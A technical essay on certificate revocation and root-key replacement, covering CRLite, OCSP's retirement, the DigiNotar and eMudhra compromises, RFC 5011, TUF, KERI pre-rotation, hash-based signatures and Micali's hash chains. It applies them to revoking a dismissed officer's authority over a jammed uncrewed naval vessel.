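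CRLSets also omitted most revocations. Google capped the file at 250 kB, and Liu and colleagues found only 41,105 of 11.5 million revocations in it, or 0.35%. Among the thousand most popular web domains, they counted 392 revoked certificates, of which only 41 had ever appeared in a CRLSet. The revocations that Google included usually arrived within two days, but some disappeared before the certificates expired, with a median of 187 days remaining. A vessel should keep each revocation it receives at least until the certificate expires, even if a newer list omits it.

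Google's selection rule would have been worse for a navy than the low total suggests. It accepted revocations that gave a compromised key as the reason, or gave no reason, and left out those that looked administrative. The revocation of a dismissed officer's certificate would properly carry the code for withdrawn privilege or changed affiliation, so Google's list would have omitted it. Even on the web, the codes are a poor guide to danger. *CRLite*, Mozilla's announcement of a complete revocation list for Firefox, reports that about half of all revocations give no specific reason. Mozilla suspects that some owners are hiding a security problem.

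### How CRLite compresses the list

Mozilla's CRLite system covers all the revocations it can find in issuers' published lists, which total about 300 MB. Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues proposed the first version in 2017, using a data structure called a Bloom filter.

A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at zero. To add a revoked certificate, a program computes several positions in the row from the certificate's details and sets those bits to one. To test a certificate, it computes the positions again and checks whether those bits are all one. The test flags every revoked certificate, but it can also flag a valid one if other certificates happen to have set the same bits.

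The 2017 design removed these false alarms with a series of filters. Its builders tested every good certificate against the first filter and put the false alarms into a second. They tested the revoked certificates against the second filter, put any accidental matches into a third, and continued until none were left. They could do this because public logs record web certificates, which gave them a nearly complete set to test in advance. By mid-2024 the filters had grown to 18 MB, with daily updates of 800 kB, and Mozilla had never turned the system on for all users.

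Schanck, who works at Mozilla, replaced the series with two levels. Suppose there are *n* certificates, of which *r* are revoked. The first level lets through every revoked certificate and about one good certificate in 2<sup>*k*</sup>. The second stores one bit for each certificate that got through, to separate the revoked from the good. The total size in bits is roughly

*rk* + *r* + (*n* − *r*)/2<sup>*k*</sup>

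On 31 October 2024 Mozilla counted 903 million certificates, of which 8.7 million were revoked. With *k* = 6, the first level of the filter takes 52 million bits and also matches about 14 million unrevoked certificates. The second level takes 23 million bits, which brings the total to about 9.4 MB.

Mozilla's actual file that day was only 7.0 MB because Schanck also divided the certificates by issuer. Some issuers revoke far more often than others, and the program can use a different *k* for each. An issuer with no revocations takes up almost no space.

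The filter gives reliable answers only for certificates that Mozilla knew about when it built the filter, so Firefox first checks that the filter covers the date the certificate entered the public logs. In a test version of Firefox, CRLite handled 93% of checks. Another 5% involved certificates the filters did not cover, and in the remaining 2% the user had not downloaded a filter. A vessel carrying such a filter could not use it to check an officer whose certificate the navy issued after the last update.

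More frequent updates use more bandwidth. Schanck estimated that updates every 6 hours, with a complete new file every 20 days, would use 493 kB per user per day. Updates every 48 hours, with a new file every 180 days, would use 150 kB. Mozilla chose updates every 12 hours when it enabled CRLite for all desktop users in Firefox 137. The average download was then 300 kB a day, half the size of Chrome's CRLSets, which held about 1% of revocations.

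### The retreat from OCSP

Once browsers could carry a complete list, issuers had less reason to answer queries. In July 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, made OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory. Issuers voted 28 to 1 for the Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023), and Google, Mozilla and Apple all supported it. The Forum's *SC-63* gives privacy as the first reason for the change, because each query shows the issuer which website someone is visiting. It also mentions frequent incidents and the high cost of a reliable service.

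Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP servers on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason and reports that the servers handled about 340 billion requests a month at their peak earlier that year. Mozilla said it would stop making OCSP queries for ordinary website certificates in Firefox 142. Google's own issuer, Google Trust Services, postponed its withdrawal of OCSP to 1 May 2026 because some users needed more time (*October 2025*, 2025). The issuer HARICA set 2 March 2026 as the date for dropping OCSP from most new certificates (*Important Notice*).

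The web abandoned OCSP mainly to protect privacy, which matters little to a navy whose vessels query its own server. But OCSP's reliability problem still applies, because a vessel that loses its link has no evidence of a credential's status unless it has stored an earlier answer. A stored revocation list would give it at least some evidence.

Programs other than browsers have been slower to change. *Ubuntu certificate revocation checks arrive in curl, OpenSSL is next* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Ubuntu added revocation checks to curl, a common tool for transferring data, in version 26.10. Support in OpenSSL is due in 27.04, thirteen years after Heartbleed. The software on an uncrewed vessel probably has more in common with these tools than with a browser, so its designers should not assume that a standard library checks for revocation unless they have tested it.

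## Compromised root and issuing keys, and their replacement

A revocation is a signed message, so it is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. When the navy revokes the dismissed officer's certificate, the issuer signs the new revocation list, and the vessel checks that signature through a chain that ends at an installed root key. This works as long as no key in that chain is compromised.

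A thief who copies the issuer's key can do more damage than a disloyal officer. The thief can sign certificates for imaginary officers, and revoking these one at a time doesn't help because the thief can always sign more. Issuers commonly sign their revocation lists with the same key, so the thief can also send the vessel a newer list that revokes the loyal officers' certificates. The navy has to revoke the issuer itself, using the key above the issuer's in the chain. A compromised root key can't be revoked this way because there is no key above it.

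### Notices signed by the compromised key

Root keys usually come in certificates too, but a root certificate is signed with its own key. Anyone can make a certificate like that, so the signature gives the vessel no reason to trust it. A higher key that could revoke the root would only become the new root.

In the basic design, only the root key can sign a notice about the root. Suppose the vessel receives a message, correctly signed with root key A, that tells it to stop trusting A and trust key B instead. The vessel can safely drop A, because either the navy sent the message to report that A is compromised or a thief has used A to sign it. But nothing in the message shows whether B belongs to the navy or the thief.

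Rivest's 1998 paper on revocation called a self-signed notice of this sort a "suicide note". Obeying one is risky because a thief who has stolen the key can send it to leave the vessel with no trusted key, and therefore no commander. This doesn't help a thief who wants to steer the vessel, but one who wants to disable a whole fleet could do it with a single message.

To replace A safely, the vessel needs something that it trusted before the theft and that the thief does not control, such as a technician with a cable, a software update signed with an unrelated key, or another key stored on board.

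### DigiNotar

Browser makers responded with software updates in 2011 after an intruder took control of the Dutch issuer DigiNotar. The intruder broke in during June and issued a false certificate for Google's domains on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed false certificates on 19 July and revoked the ones it found, but did not tell the browser makers. In late August an Iranian Gmail user reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites could use. DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate on 29 August, seven weeks after it was issued.

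Investigators from the security firm Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates but could not be sure they had found them all, because the intruder had tampered with the records. An issuer can put a certificate on a revocation list only if it knows the serial number. DigiNotar's online status server could not flag unknown certificates either, because it returned "good" for any serial number that had not been revoked. It had received queries about the false Google certificate from around 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

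The intruder controlled the machines that used DigiNotar's private keys, so there was no need to copy the keys. Revoking individual certificates could not restore trust, so the browser makers removed DigiNotar's root certificates. They could do this because they signed their updates with keys that did not depend on DigiNotar. Microsoft and Mozilla acted within about a day of the public report, and Apple updated Macs on 9 September. iPhones were not updated until October, when a new version of their operating system came out.

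Removing a root also cuts off its legitimate users. The Dutch government used DigiNotar certificates for many of its services, and at its request Microsoft delayed the update in the Netherlands for a week. A navy that deletes a compromised root from its vessels would cut off every loyal officer whose certificate depends on it, unless a replacement is already in place.

### eMudhra

In the October 2026 incident at the Indian issuer eMudhra, the weak keys were one level lower. Markovic (2026) reports in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* that eMudhra generated the certificates for eight issuing keys on 30 April 2025, in a batch of 24. All eight private keys were numbers below 256, whereas a sound key would have been a random number with over 100 digits. eMudhra blamed a faulty script that had created a second, weaker set of keys with labels similar to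 those of the proper keys.

A fixed calculation produces the public key from the private number. An attacker can run that calculation for every number below 256 and see which result matches the public key in the certificate. Helme recovered the keys this way on a laptop in under a second, without breaking into any system. Six of the eight keys certified websites, and the other two certified software.

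The response was fast once someone looked:

- **17 October:** a researcher known as Wayne found the flaw, signed a test message with each of the eight keys and reported it to the browser makers and eMudhra. Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates the same day.
- **18 October:** eMudhra revoked them.
- **19 October:** Apple blocked them.
- **20 October:** Microsoft blocked them, and Mozilla made the incident public.

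Detection took 535 days, and blocking then took between a few hours and three days. Faster delivery of revocations would have shortened only the blocking time.

The browsers were also already the best protected software. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public notice, explains that the main browsers accept only certificates that appear in public logs, and that the logs had no entries for these issuing keys from the period when the keys were weak. An attacker therefore could not have used the keys against those browsers. Many other programs do not require logging, and nobody knows whether attackers targeted them.

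Those other programs were also the slowest to fix, because many of them never check revocation information. The notice lists new versions of Ubuntu, Debian, Node.js, the Go and Python toolchains and others, and someone had to build and then install each one. FreeBSD's fix was still pending when the notice came out. Mozilla's Dennis Jackson was worried about devices and applications that have no reliable way to learn of a revocation, and a vessel at sea is one of these.

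Removing eMudhra's root also did not fully solve the problem, because another issuer, Sectigo, had cross-signed all eight keys in May 2025, issuing its own certificates for them. This gave each key a second chain, ending at Sectigo's root, so software that dropped only eMudhra's root would still have accepted forgeries. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public record of the incident, shows that Mozilla removed the root, but it closed both chains by blocking the issuing keys. A navy that lets an ally's issuer certify its keys would need to keep track of every such chain.

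The same company had made an earlier mistake in May 2025, when staff generated revocation lists for six issuing keys by hand and signed them with the wrong private key, according to Mozilla's record of that case. No program could verify the lists, so any revocations they contained were useless. A navy should test an emergency revocation on a spare vessel in port before relying on it, because a jammed vessel cannot report that the signature failed.

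### Keys fixed in hardware

Some devices cannot accept a replacement key even from a technician. Intel Boot Guard, for example, checks a computer's startup code before the processor runs it. The manufacturer burns a hash of its public key (a short digest that identifies the key) into fuses in the chipset, and nobody can reset a fuse. This stops an attacker from substituting another key.

In 2023, a ransomware group published data stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and the firmware security firm Binarly found private Boot Guard keys in it. MSI could put new keys in new models, but it could not replace the keys in computers it had already sold, because their fuses cannot be changed. To use a stolen key, an attacker must still be able to write altered code to the machine. Someone who has captured a vessel can do this, and a dishonest technician may be able to as well.

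Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys*, guidance from a maker of embedded chips, describes a compromise for devices without a network, which is to install spare keys at the factory:

1. The factory writes several public keys into memory that nobody can change later. The owner keeps the matching private keys, preferably in different places.
2. The device also has a revocation table, which only its startup code can write to.
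3. Each new piece of software indicates which key signed it, for instance by the key's position in the list.
4. The startup code rejects the software if the table marks that key as revoked. Otherwise it checks the signature.
5. After a compromise, the device marks the bad key as revoked and the owner signs with one of the spares.

The number of replacement keys is fixed at manufacture and limited by memory, particularly for keys designed to withstand quantum computers. Microchip gives 2,592 bytes for a public key in one such scheme, ML-DSA-87, against 133 bytes for a conventional one, so ten spare ML-DSA-87 keys would take about 26 kB. The device can instead store a hash of each key, at perhaps 32 bytes, and the sender then includes the full key with the software. The device hashes the key it receives and checks whether the result is in its list.

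The same table could hold the patrol vessel's root keys, but the designers would have to decide which keys can revoke which. If any valid key can revoke any other, a thief who has key 1 can revoke all the spares and be the only one able to command the vessel. It is safer to let each key revoke only itself and the keys before it in the list. A thief with key 1 then cannot revoke key 2. A thief with the last key could still revoke every key, so the navy should guard that one most closely.

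Until the navy's revocation arrives, the thief can keep using key 1, and jamming can delay the revocation until the mission ends. But with the spare keys, the vessel will accept the revocation when it arrives, whoever delivers it.

### The internet's root key and RFC 5011

The domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses, has its own root key. Servers called resolvers look up names for users, and many of them check signatures on the answers through a chain that ends at this key. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, cannot visit all those resolvers to change the key, so the current key has to sign its successor. *Rolling the Root Key* (Huston, 2026) describes this as "old" signs "new".

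A notice signed by the present key proves little if a thief may have that key. The standard for automatic updates, RFC 5011, deals with this by making resolvers wait:

1. The owner publishes the new key in the list of root keys and signs the list with the present key.
2. A resolver that sees the new key starts a timer, normally of 30 days.
3. If it receives a validly signed list without the new key during that time, it abandons the process and resets the timer.
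4. If the new key is still there in a valid list after 30 days, the resolver starts to trust it.
5. The owner later begins signing with the new key.
6. To retire the old key, the owner publishes it with a marker called the revoke bit, in a list that the old key has itself signed. Resolvers stop trusting it at once and permanently.

The revoke bit takes effect immediately because a key can revoke only itself, and a self-signed revocation is credible no matter who sends it. Choosing a successor is the only step that requires a delay.

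The wait protects a resolver that still receives lists from the real owner. A thief can send it a list containing the thief's own new key, but the next genuine list will lack that key and reset the timer. A jammed vessel would receive no genuine lists. If a thief with the navy's root key began sending false lists just after the vessel's last contact, at 06:00 on day 10, the vessel would adopt the thief's new key on day 40. The 30-day mission ends before then, but on a 90-day mission the thief would have a second key for the last 50 days, and revoking the stolen key would not remove it. The thief could also give orders with the stolen key throughout the wait.

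A thief can also set the revoke bit. If that leaves the resolver with no trusted root key, RFC 5011 requires it to behave as if it had never had one, so it accepts unsigned answers unless another trusted key covers them. That is defensible for looking up web addresses, but an armed vessel following the same rule would obey unsigned orders. Designers who borrow the standard should instead make the vessel reject unsigned orders when it has no trusted root key.

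The wait also delays the honest owner, so a replacement key helps in an emergency only if devices already trust it. *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, published by IANA, the ICANN department that manages the root key, describes a plan to keep each new key on standby for about two years before using it. If the current key failed during that time, most resolvers would already have the replacement.

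### How many resolvers missed the change

ICANN created the first root key in 2010 and planned to replace it in October 2017. By then, resolvers had begun to report which keys they trusted. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) says that some resolvers seemed to have only the old key, while others reported keys that had never existed or contradicted their own earlier reports. ICANN postponed the change for a year, and the organisers used the time to contact software developers who had not added the new key to their code.

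The change finally took place on 11 October 2018. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018), written more than two weeks later, reported only a handful of affected resolvers, all of which had recovered as far as ICANN knew. Two internet providers, eir in Ireland and Consolidated Communications in Vermont, had outages around that time. A conference presentation (Kulikova, 2018) says the key change may have been the cause.

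*Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels, 2019) reports that after the switch, requests for the root keys rose to 75 times their previous level at the servers run by Verisign, Wessels's employer. They eventually made up about 7% of those servers' traffic. The surge ended only around 22 March 2019, when ICANN removed the revoked key from the published list. A fleet that responds to a key change by repeatedly requesting keys could overload a narrow satellite link.

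The second replacement took even longer to prepare. ICANN generated a key in 2023 but never put it into service, because the secure hardware that held it was nearing the end of its manufacturer's support. ICANN generated another in 2024, after moving to a different supplier, and published it in the root zone on 11 January 2025. It switched to the new key 21 months later, on 11 October 2026. Hardware that stores spare keys for the life of a ship could also outlast its manufacturer's support.

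Before the switch, two ways of measuring readiness gave very different results. Wessels and Arends found that more than 95% of reporting resolvers had adopted the new key. Huston measured users instead, by placing test pictures in online advertisements. A resolver would let one picture load if it trusted the new key and block it otherwise. In April 2026, fewer than 20% of users behind signature-checking resolvers appeared to have the new key. When he added another test to sharpen the result, 12% appeared to have it, 7% appeared not to, and the results for the rest were unclear.

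Huston found his own result improbable. A blocked lookup looks like a server fault, so the user's computer often tries a different resolver, which spoils the test. But he also points out that a count of resolvers does not show how many people depend on each one, and that the count omits resolvers that send no reports.

The outcome fits the more optimistic count. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone as planned. It was assessing reports that some systems were affected. The remaining step, revoking the old key, is due on 11 January 2027.

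This is good evidence that a large population of connected machines can replace a root key almost unnoticed, given nearly two years' warning. It is less informative about machines that were switched off or out of contact. ICANN warned before the switch that networks whose signature-checking resolvers lacked the new key would lose name lookups entirely. A resolver that had been in storage since 2024 would have lacked the new key on its return and could not have recovered automatically, because the old key no longer signed the list. Someone would have had to install the new key by hand or with a software update.

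Systems can also keep trusting a key after it has been revoked. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still trusted the 2010 key in July 2026, seven years after its revocation. Huston put the figure at about 0.5% in March 2025 and suspects that some operating systems still ship with the old key. If so, installing new software could restore trust in a revoked key. Restoring a backup or factory settings on the patrol vessel could do the same, so the record of revoked keys needs to be stored where neither operation can erase it.

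### The expiry of Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates

Personal computers also had a root change in 2026. Secure Boot, a PC firmware feature, allows only approved software to start the machine. Most PCs hold Microsoft certificates from 2011 for this purpose, and these expired in June and October 2026. Microsoft had prepared replacements in 2023 and distributed them through Windows updates, with help from manufacturers' firmware updates.

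In the firmware, a platform key, normally the manufacturer's, controls who may change the list of key-exchange keys. Those keys authorise changes to a list of approved signers and a list of forbidden software. The expiring certificates included Microsoft's key-exchange key as well as its approved signers, so a computer that missed the replacements would be unable to verify later changes to either list.

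Such a computer keeps working, since Secure Boot firmware generally ignores expiry dates, partly because it has no trustworthy clock when it starts. Microsoft told owners that PCs without the new certificates would still start and install ordinary updates, but would no longer receive security fixes for the startup process, including new entries on the list of forbidden software.

A DNS resolver that misses the change stops giving answers, so its operator soon notices. A PC that misses it still appears to work normally, while accepting startup software that Microsoft may since have forbidden. For a vessel's commanding keys, the PC's behaviour would be more dangerous, because a vessel that kept obeying an old root would give headquarters no sign that anything was wrong. The resolver's behaviour is safer against a thief, but it could leave the vessel adrift.

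### Requiring several signatures

RFC 5011 allows a single key to authorize its successor, so it relies on a delay to give people time to detect the use of a stolen key. The Update Framework (TUF), a design for distributing software securely, relies on multiple signatures instead. Its root is a signed file that lists several keys and how many of them must sign any change. The right number depends on who holds the keys and how far they trust one another.

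Suppose the vessel leaves port with version 4 of the file, which lists five keyholders and requires three signatures. While it is away the navy replaces one keyholder and issues version 5. The vessel accepts version 5 only if:

- at least three keys listed in version 4 have signed it;
- enough of the keys listed in version 5 have signed it too, which proves that the new keyholders really have their keys; and
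- its version number is exactly one higher than the vessel's present file.

A vessel that missed several changes works through them in order. If it holds version 4 and the navy has reached version 7, the vessel fetches 5, then 6, then 7, checking each against the one before. It checks the expiry date only on the last, so it can still update after a long absence. The navy must keep every old version available, because version 7 alone may carry no signature from a key the returning vessel recognises.

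A thief with one stolen root key can't change anything, and the other keyholders can remove that key at their next opportunity. A thief with three of the five keys can write a new root file and lock out the navy. Old keys remain dangerous even after they are replaced. Once the navy has moved to version 7, updated vessels reject anything signed only with the version 4 keys, but a vessel that has been out of contact since version 4 will still accept a false version 5 signed with those keys. The navy should guard old root keys until the last vessel that trusts them has returned, and then destroy them.

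A TUF root key authorises other keys to sign everyday orders, so the root key itself can stay in a safe. If someone steals one of the everyday keys, they can use it until the vessel receives a new root file or the key's authority expires. TUF lets the vessel verify that the new root file is genuine, but a jammer can still block its delivery.

### Committing to the next key in advance

In all schemes where the old key signs the new one, a thief who has the current key can name its successor. KERI, a system for managing digital identities, prevents this by fixing the successor before anyone uses the current key, a technique called pre-rotation.

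Before departure, the navy generates two key pairs. It installs the first public key, *pk*₁, on the vessel together with a hash of the second:

*c*₂ = *H*(*pk*₂)

The hash function *H* is easy to compute, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from *c*₂ to *pk*₂ or find a different key with the same hash. To change keys, the navy sends a message *m* that contains *pk*₂ and the hash of a third key, *c*₃ = *H*(*pk*₃), and signs it with the second private key. The vessel accepts the change only if

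*H*(*pk*₂) = *c*₂ and Verify(*pk*₂, *m*, signature) = true

It then replaces *pk*₁ with *pk*₂ and stores *c*₃ for next time. The navy can repeat this indefinitely, so the chain, unlike a factory table, has no fixed length.

A thief who has the first private key can sign orders but cannot replace the key, because the vessel will accept only one particular public key as the replacement and the thief does not have the matching private key. The officer could also hold only the first key, for everyday orders, while headquarters keeps the second in a safe until it needs to remove the officer. The officer could then not prevent or forge the change, though jamming could still delay it for up to 480 hours.

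The scheme fails if the navy stores both private keys together and a thief steals them. It also fails if the navy loses the second key, because the vessel will accept no other. The second key also becomes as exposed as any other working key once the navy starts using it. Suppose the navy changes to key 2 while one vessel is out of contact, and a thief later steals key 2. That vessel will still accept key 2 as the next key, so the thief can send it a false change message that names the thief's own key as the third. KERI counters this with witnesses, which are independent servers that sign the first version of each change they see and refuse any conflicting version. A vessel can require their signatures if it carries their public keys.

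### When the algorithm fails

All of these methods assume that a thief has some of the keys and the owner still has others. That assumption fails if the signature algorithm is broken, because an attacker can then forge signatures using only the public keys. The effect is the same as a theft of every key at once, including the key that signs revocations.

Each remedy then has to be judged again:

- Spare keys of the same type are as weak as the key they replace, provided the attacker can see them.
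- Under RFC 5011, the attacker can sign for the present key and nominate a successor.
- A TUF root that requires three signatures requires three forgeries. That helps if each key takes a year of computing to break, but hardly at all if each takes an hour.
- A KERI commitment still hides the next public key behind its hash. Once the navy reveals that key, however, the attacker can start on it, so the next key needs to use a different algorithm.

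The navy cannot solve the problem by announcing the failure either. A warning to stop trusting an algorithm, signed with that algorithm, is another suicide note. The vessel can accept the warning, because a forger could send it only if the algorithm were broken, but it cannot rely on anything in the message about a replacement. The means of replacing the algorithm therefore has to be on board before the algorithm is broken.

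The joint statement that Anthropic and OpenAI issued in December 2026 makes this more than a theoretical worry, although the companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies still moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

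The statement does not prove that conventional signatures are broken, but a vessel on a long mission should still carry a reserve from a different signature family. The statement gives some support to choosing that reserve from the newer standards. Even these should not be the only defence, because HAWK, which was attacked in July, has the same purpose, although it is not one of the adopted standards.

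### Hash-based signatures as a reserve

The most conservative choice for a reserve is a signature built entirely from a hash function. Leslie Lamport described the basic idea in the 1970s. To prepare to sign a single yes-or-no answer, the navy picks two long random numbers, *x*₀ for no and *x*₁ for yes, and installs their hashes, *H*(*x*₀) and *H*(*x*₁), on the vessel. To sign "yes", the navy reveals *x*₁. The vessel hashes it and compares the result with the stored *H*(*x*₁). Nobody else could have supplied *x*₁, because finding it from its hash is infeasible.

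A real message needs more than one bit, so the navy condenses it into a 256-bit digest and prepares a pair of secret numbers for each bit, 512 numbers in all. If each number and each hash is 32 bytes, the public key is 16 kB and a signature is 8 kB.

Each key can safely sign only one message. If the navy signs two different messages with the same key, it reveals both secrets wherever their digests differ, and an attacker can combine them to sign other messages. Ralph Merkle solved this by joining many one-time keys in a tree. The navy hashes each one-time public key, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. The vessel stores only that value. Each signature includes the one-time public key and the neighbouring hashes on its way up the tree, so the vessel can repeat the calculation and check the result against the stored value. A tree with ten levels of pairing covers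 1,024 messages and adds ten hashes, or 320 bytes, to each signature.

Two standard schemes of this kind, LMS and XMSS, require the signer to track which keys it has used. Restoring the signing computer from an old backup could erase part of that record and cause a disastrous reuse of a key. SLH-DSA, one of the newer US standards, needs no such record but has larger signatures, from about 8 kB to 50 kB depending on the version. Over a 2,400 bit-per-second radio link, the smallest would take about 26 seconds to send and the largest nearly three minutes. That delay is acceptable for a message the navy hopes never to send, though it would be awkward for routine orders.

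Hash-based signatures are attractive because they add almost no new risk. Conventional signatures already use a hash function to condense the message, so a sufficiently bad break in the hash function would defeat them too. A hash-based signature depends only on the hash function, and not on a mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, that an attacker might find a way to solve.

On the patrol vessel, the reserve could be a hash-based root key that can only retire an algorithm or install a new root. Headquarters would keep the reserve's private key offline and well away from the everyday keys, because anyone who stole it could take over the vessel completely.

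A reserve of this sort still depends on a message getting through. If an attacker breaks the everyday algorithm and jams the link, the vessel will accept forged orders because it has received no warning that the algorithm has failed. The navy can avoid this by requiring two signatures on each important order from the start, one conventional and one hash-based. An attacker who breaks the conventional scheme then still cannot produce a valid order, even if no warning reaches the vessel. The second signature adds at least several kilobytes to each order, and it does not protect against the dismissed officer, who would normally hold both keys.

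## Revocation news carried with orders and through other machines

The officer's orders can reach a jammed vessel, and other ships and supply boats may reach it too. Any of these can bring signed evidence about the officer's key. The vessel does not have to trust the carrier, because it checks the issuer's signature on the evidence. A hostile carrier can only delay or withhold the evidence.

### Rivest's case against revocation lists

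Rivest, in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), proposed that the signer of a message should bring the evidence. His argument rests on three propositions:

1. The party that accepts a message should decide how recent the evidence must be.
2. The signer can and should supply all the evidence, including proof that it is recent.
3. The simplest proof of this kind is a newly issued certificate.

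His example is an electronic badge checker at the door of a sensitive room. It may need evidence no more than a day old that a visitor still works for the company, and a weekly revocation list cannot provide that. If employees must show a certificate issued within the past day, someone fired last week will not have one to show.

Rivest defended the second proposition for its efficiency, not its security. The signer can query the issuer as easily as the acceptor can, may be able to reuse the answer, and takes work off a busy server. For the patrol vessel, the proposition becomes a matter of security, because an officer ashore can usually reach the issuer at headquarters when the vessel cannot.

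He also proposed certificates with a guaranteed period followed by a probable one. During the guaranteed period, the issuer promises not to revoke the certificate. During the probable period, the issuer expects the certificate to remain good, but a careful acceptor may ask for a newer one. A navy could let its vessels accept any order in the first period and only low-risk orders in the second. Li and Feigenbaum object that a statement about the probable period can later turn out to be false.

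A separate system would handle stolen keys. An agency would register each key, collect reports of compromise (including notices signed with the key itself) and issue "certificates of health" for keys not reported compromised. In a navy, the personnel office could confirm that an officer still holds the post, while a security office confirms that nobody has reported the officer's key stolen. If the vessel required both statements, either office could stop the officer's orders by withholding its statement.

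McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A Response to "Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?"*, replied that many objections to revocation lists come from the settings critics assume, not from the lists themselves. They analysed three settings and found that a list is the most efficient way to distribute revocations in some of them. Li and Feigenbaum also think that no scheme suits every case. One list works well for a company's internal server, which has a good connection and checks many employees' certificates. Web browsers are numerous and each checks few certificates, so it is more efficient for a website to fetch one short proof and show it to all of them.

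This is a fair reply to a paper about efficiency, but efficiency hardly matters to a vessel that receives a few orders a day, and who can reach the issuer does matter. The vessel can also carry a revocation list, since a navy's list would be small.

### Micali's hash chain

Rivest recommended a scheme by the cryptographer Silvio Micali for renewing certificates cheaply. Corestreet's *Certificate revocation system*, a patent on the method, gives the financial motive. A study for the US government had estimated that a certificate system for three million federal users would cost $10.8 billion a year if each user checked 100 signatures a day. Transmitting revocation lists would account for $10.2 billion of that.

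Micali's method replaces the list with one short number per certificate per day. For a certificate that lasts a year, it works as follows:

1. The issuer picks a secret random number, *Y*₀.
2. It hashes this number 365 times. That is, it computes *Y*₁ = *H*(*Y*₀), then *Y*₂ = *H*(*Y*₁), and so on up to *Y*₃₆₅.
3. It puts *Y*₃₆₅ in the certificate and signs the certificate in the usual way.
4. On day *i*, if the key is still good, it releases the value *Y*<sub>365−*i*</sub>.
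5. Anyone who wants to check the key hashes that value *i* times and compares the result with the *Y*₃₆₅ in the certificate.

On day 100, for example, the issuer releases *Y*₂₆₅, which it made by hashing the secret 265 times. The vessel hashes it 100 more times:

*H*<sup>100</sup>(*Y*₂₆₅) = *Y*₃₆₅

The match proves that the issuer considered the key good on day 100, because nobody else could have produced *Y*₂₆₅ before its release. The token for day 101 is *Y*₂₆₄. Computing it from *Y*₂₆₅ would mean running the hash function backwards, which is infeasible, and hashing forwards gives only the tokens for earlier days. To revoke the key on day 101, the issuer stops releasing values.

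The patent adds a second chain of "no" values, which the issuer releases after a revocation so that a user can tell a revoked key from a lost message. A "no" value would end the officer's authority as soon as it reached the vessel, whoever delivered it.

The computer that hands out the values needs little trust. It can withhold them, but it cannot make a revoked key look good or a good key look revoked, because either would require reversing the hash. Anyone can therefore relay the values to the vessel, which can check them with only the certificate and a clock that nobody has turned back.

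They are also small. The patent suggests 100-bit values, and a modern design might use 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Sending 32 bytes over a 2,400 bit-per-second radio link takes about a tenth of a second. For a statement signed with the quantum-resistant scheme ML-DSA-87, the signature alone would take about 15 seconds.

The intervals can be shorter than a day. Hourly tokens for a 30-day mission require a chain of 720 hashes, which a modern processor can easily compute. The vessel can also store the last value it verified and hash only back to that. The weak point is *Y*₀. Anyone who steals it can produce every token for the life of the certificate, so the navy must keep it well away from the officer.

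### Tokens on the patrol vessel

Suppose headquarters releases a token for the officer's key every hour, and the vessel accepts a new order only if it comes with a token no more than 12 hours old. The navy dismisses the officer at noon on day 10 and withholds the noon token. The officer's last token dates from 11:00, so the vessel will accept it until 23:00. After that, it refuses every new order the officer signs, however long the jamming lasts. This cuts the time during which the vessel would accept the dismissed officer's orders from 480 hours to 11.

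A 12-hour limit on the vessel's contact with headquarters would stop the officer about as quickly. But if contacts came at random, that rule would make the vessel refuse valid orders 37% of the time. With tokens, whether the vessel refuses a valid order depends on the officer's link to headquarters instead of the vessel's. An officer ashore may have a telephone line, a data network and a radio, and can get a fresh token at almost any hour. The navy can therefore set a much shorter limit without losing control of the vessel.

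How short the limit on a token's age can be depends on how the orders travel. If a boat takes nine hours to reach the vessel, the token is at least nine hours old when it arrives, so a six-hour limit would rule out delivery by boat. A short-range radio relay might take minutes.

The dismissed officer can still do a lot of harm in 11 hours. A single order to sail to a distant position and stay there would take the vessel off its patrol for the rest of the mission, because the token's expiry does not cancel an order the vessel has already accepted.

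The rule also hurts loyal commanders. If a forward base loses its link to headquarters, a serving officer there cannot get tokens, and after 12 hours the vessel refuses that officer. Giving the officer a week's tokens in advance would solve this, but a dismissed officer would keep them. To paralyse the fleet, an enemy could attack the office that issues tokens instead of jamming each vessel. The navy could issue tokens from several sites, but each site that holds *Y*₀ is another place to steal it from.

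A token shows only that the key is good. For an order to open fire, the navy might also want proof that headquarters has approved that particular order. The vessel could give the messenger a random number, as in a fresh online status check, and require headquarters to sign that number together with the order. This would satisfy strong stale-safety without using the jammed link, but it would need a return journey by boat or a second radio relay that the enemy has not found.

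### Stapling and must-staple

The web tried a version of the same idea, called stapling, in which a website fetches its certificate's revocation status and sends it with the certificate, so browsers need not query the issuer. Sullivan explains in *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters*, a post for the internet company Cloudflare, that this does not stop a thief with a revoked certificate. Because many websites do not staple, browsers tolerate a missing status, so the thief can leave it out.

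Must-staple closes that gap with an instruction inside the certificate that tells browsers to refuse it unless a current status answer comes with it. The thief cannot remove the instruction without invalidating the issuer's signature. But a saved "good" answer still works until it expires, as the dismissed officer's 11:00 token does.

Must-staple depends on browsers, website software and issuers, and Chung, Lok and colleagues found problems with all three in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (2018). Only 29,709 of 112.8 million valid certificates carried the instruction, or fewer than three in 10,000.

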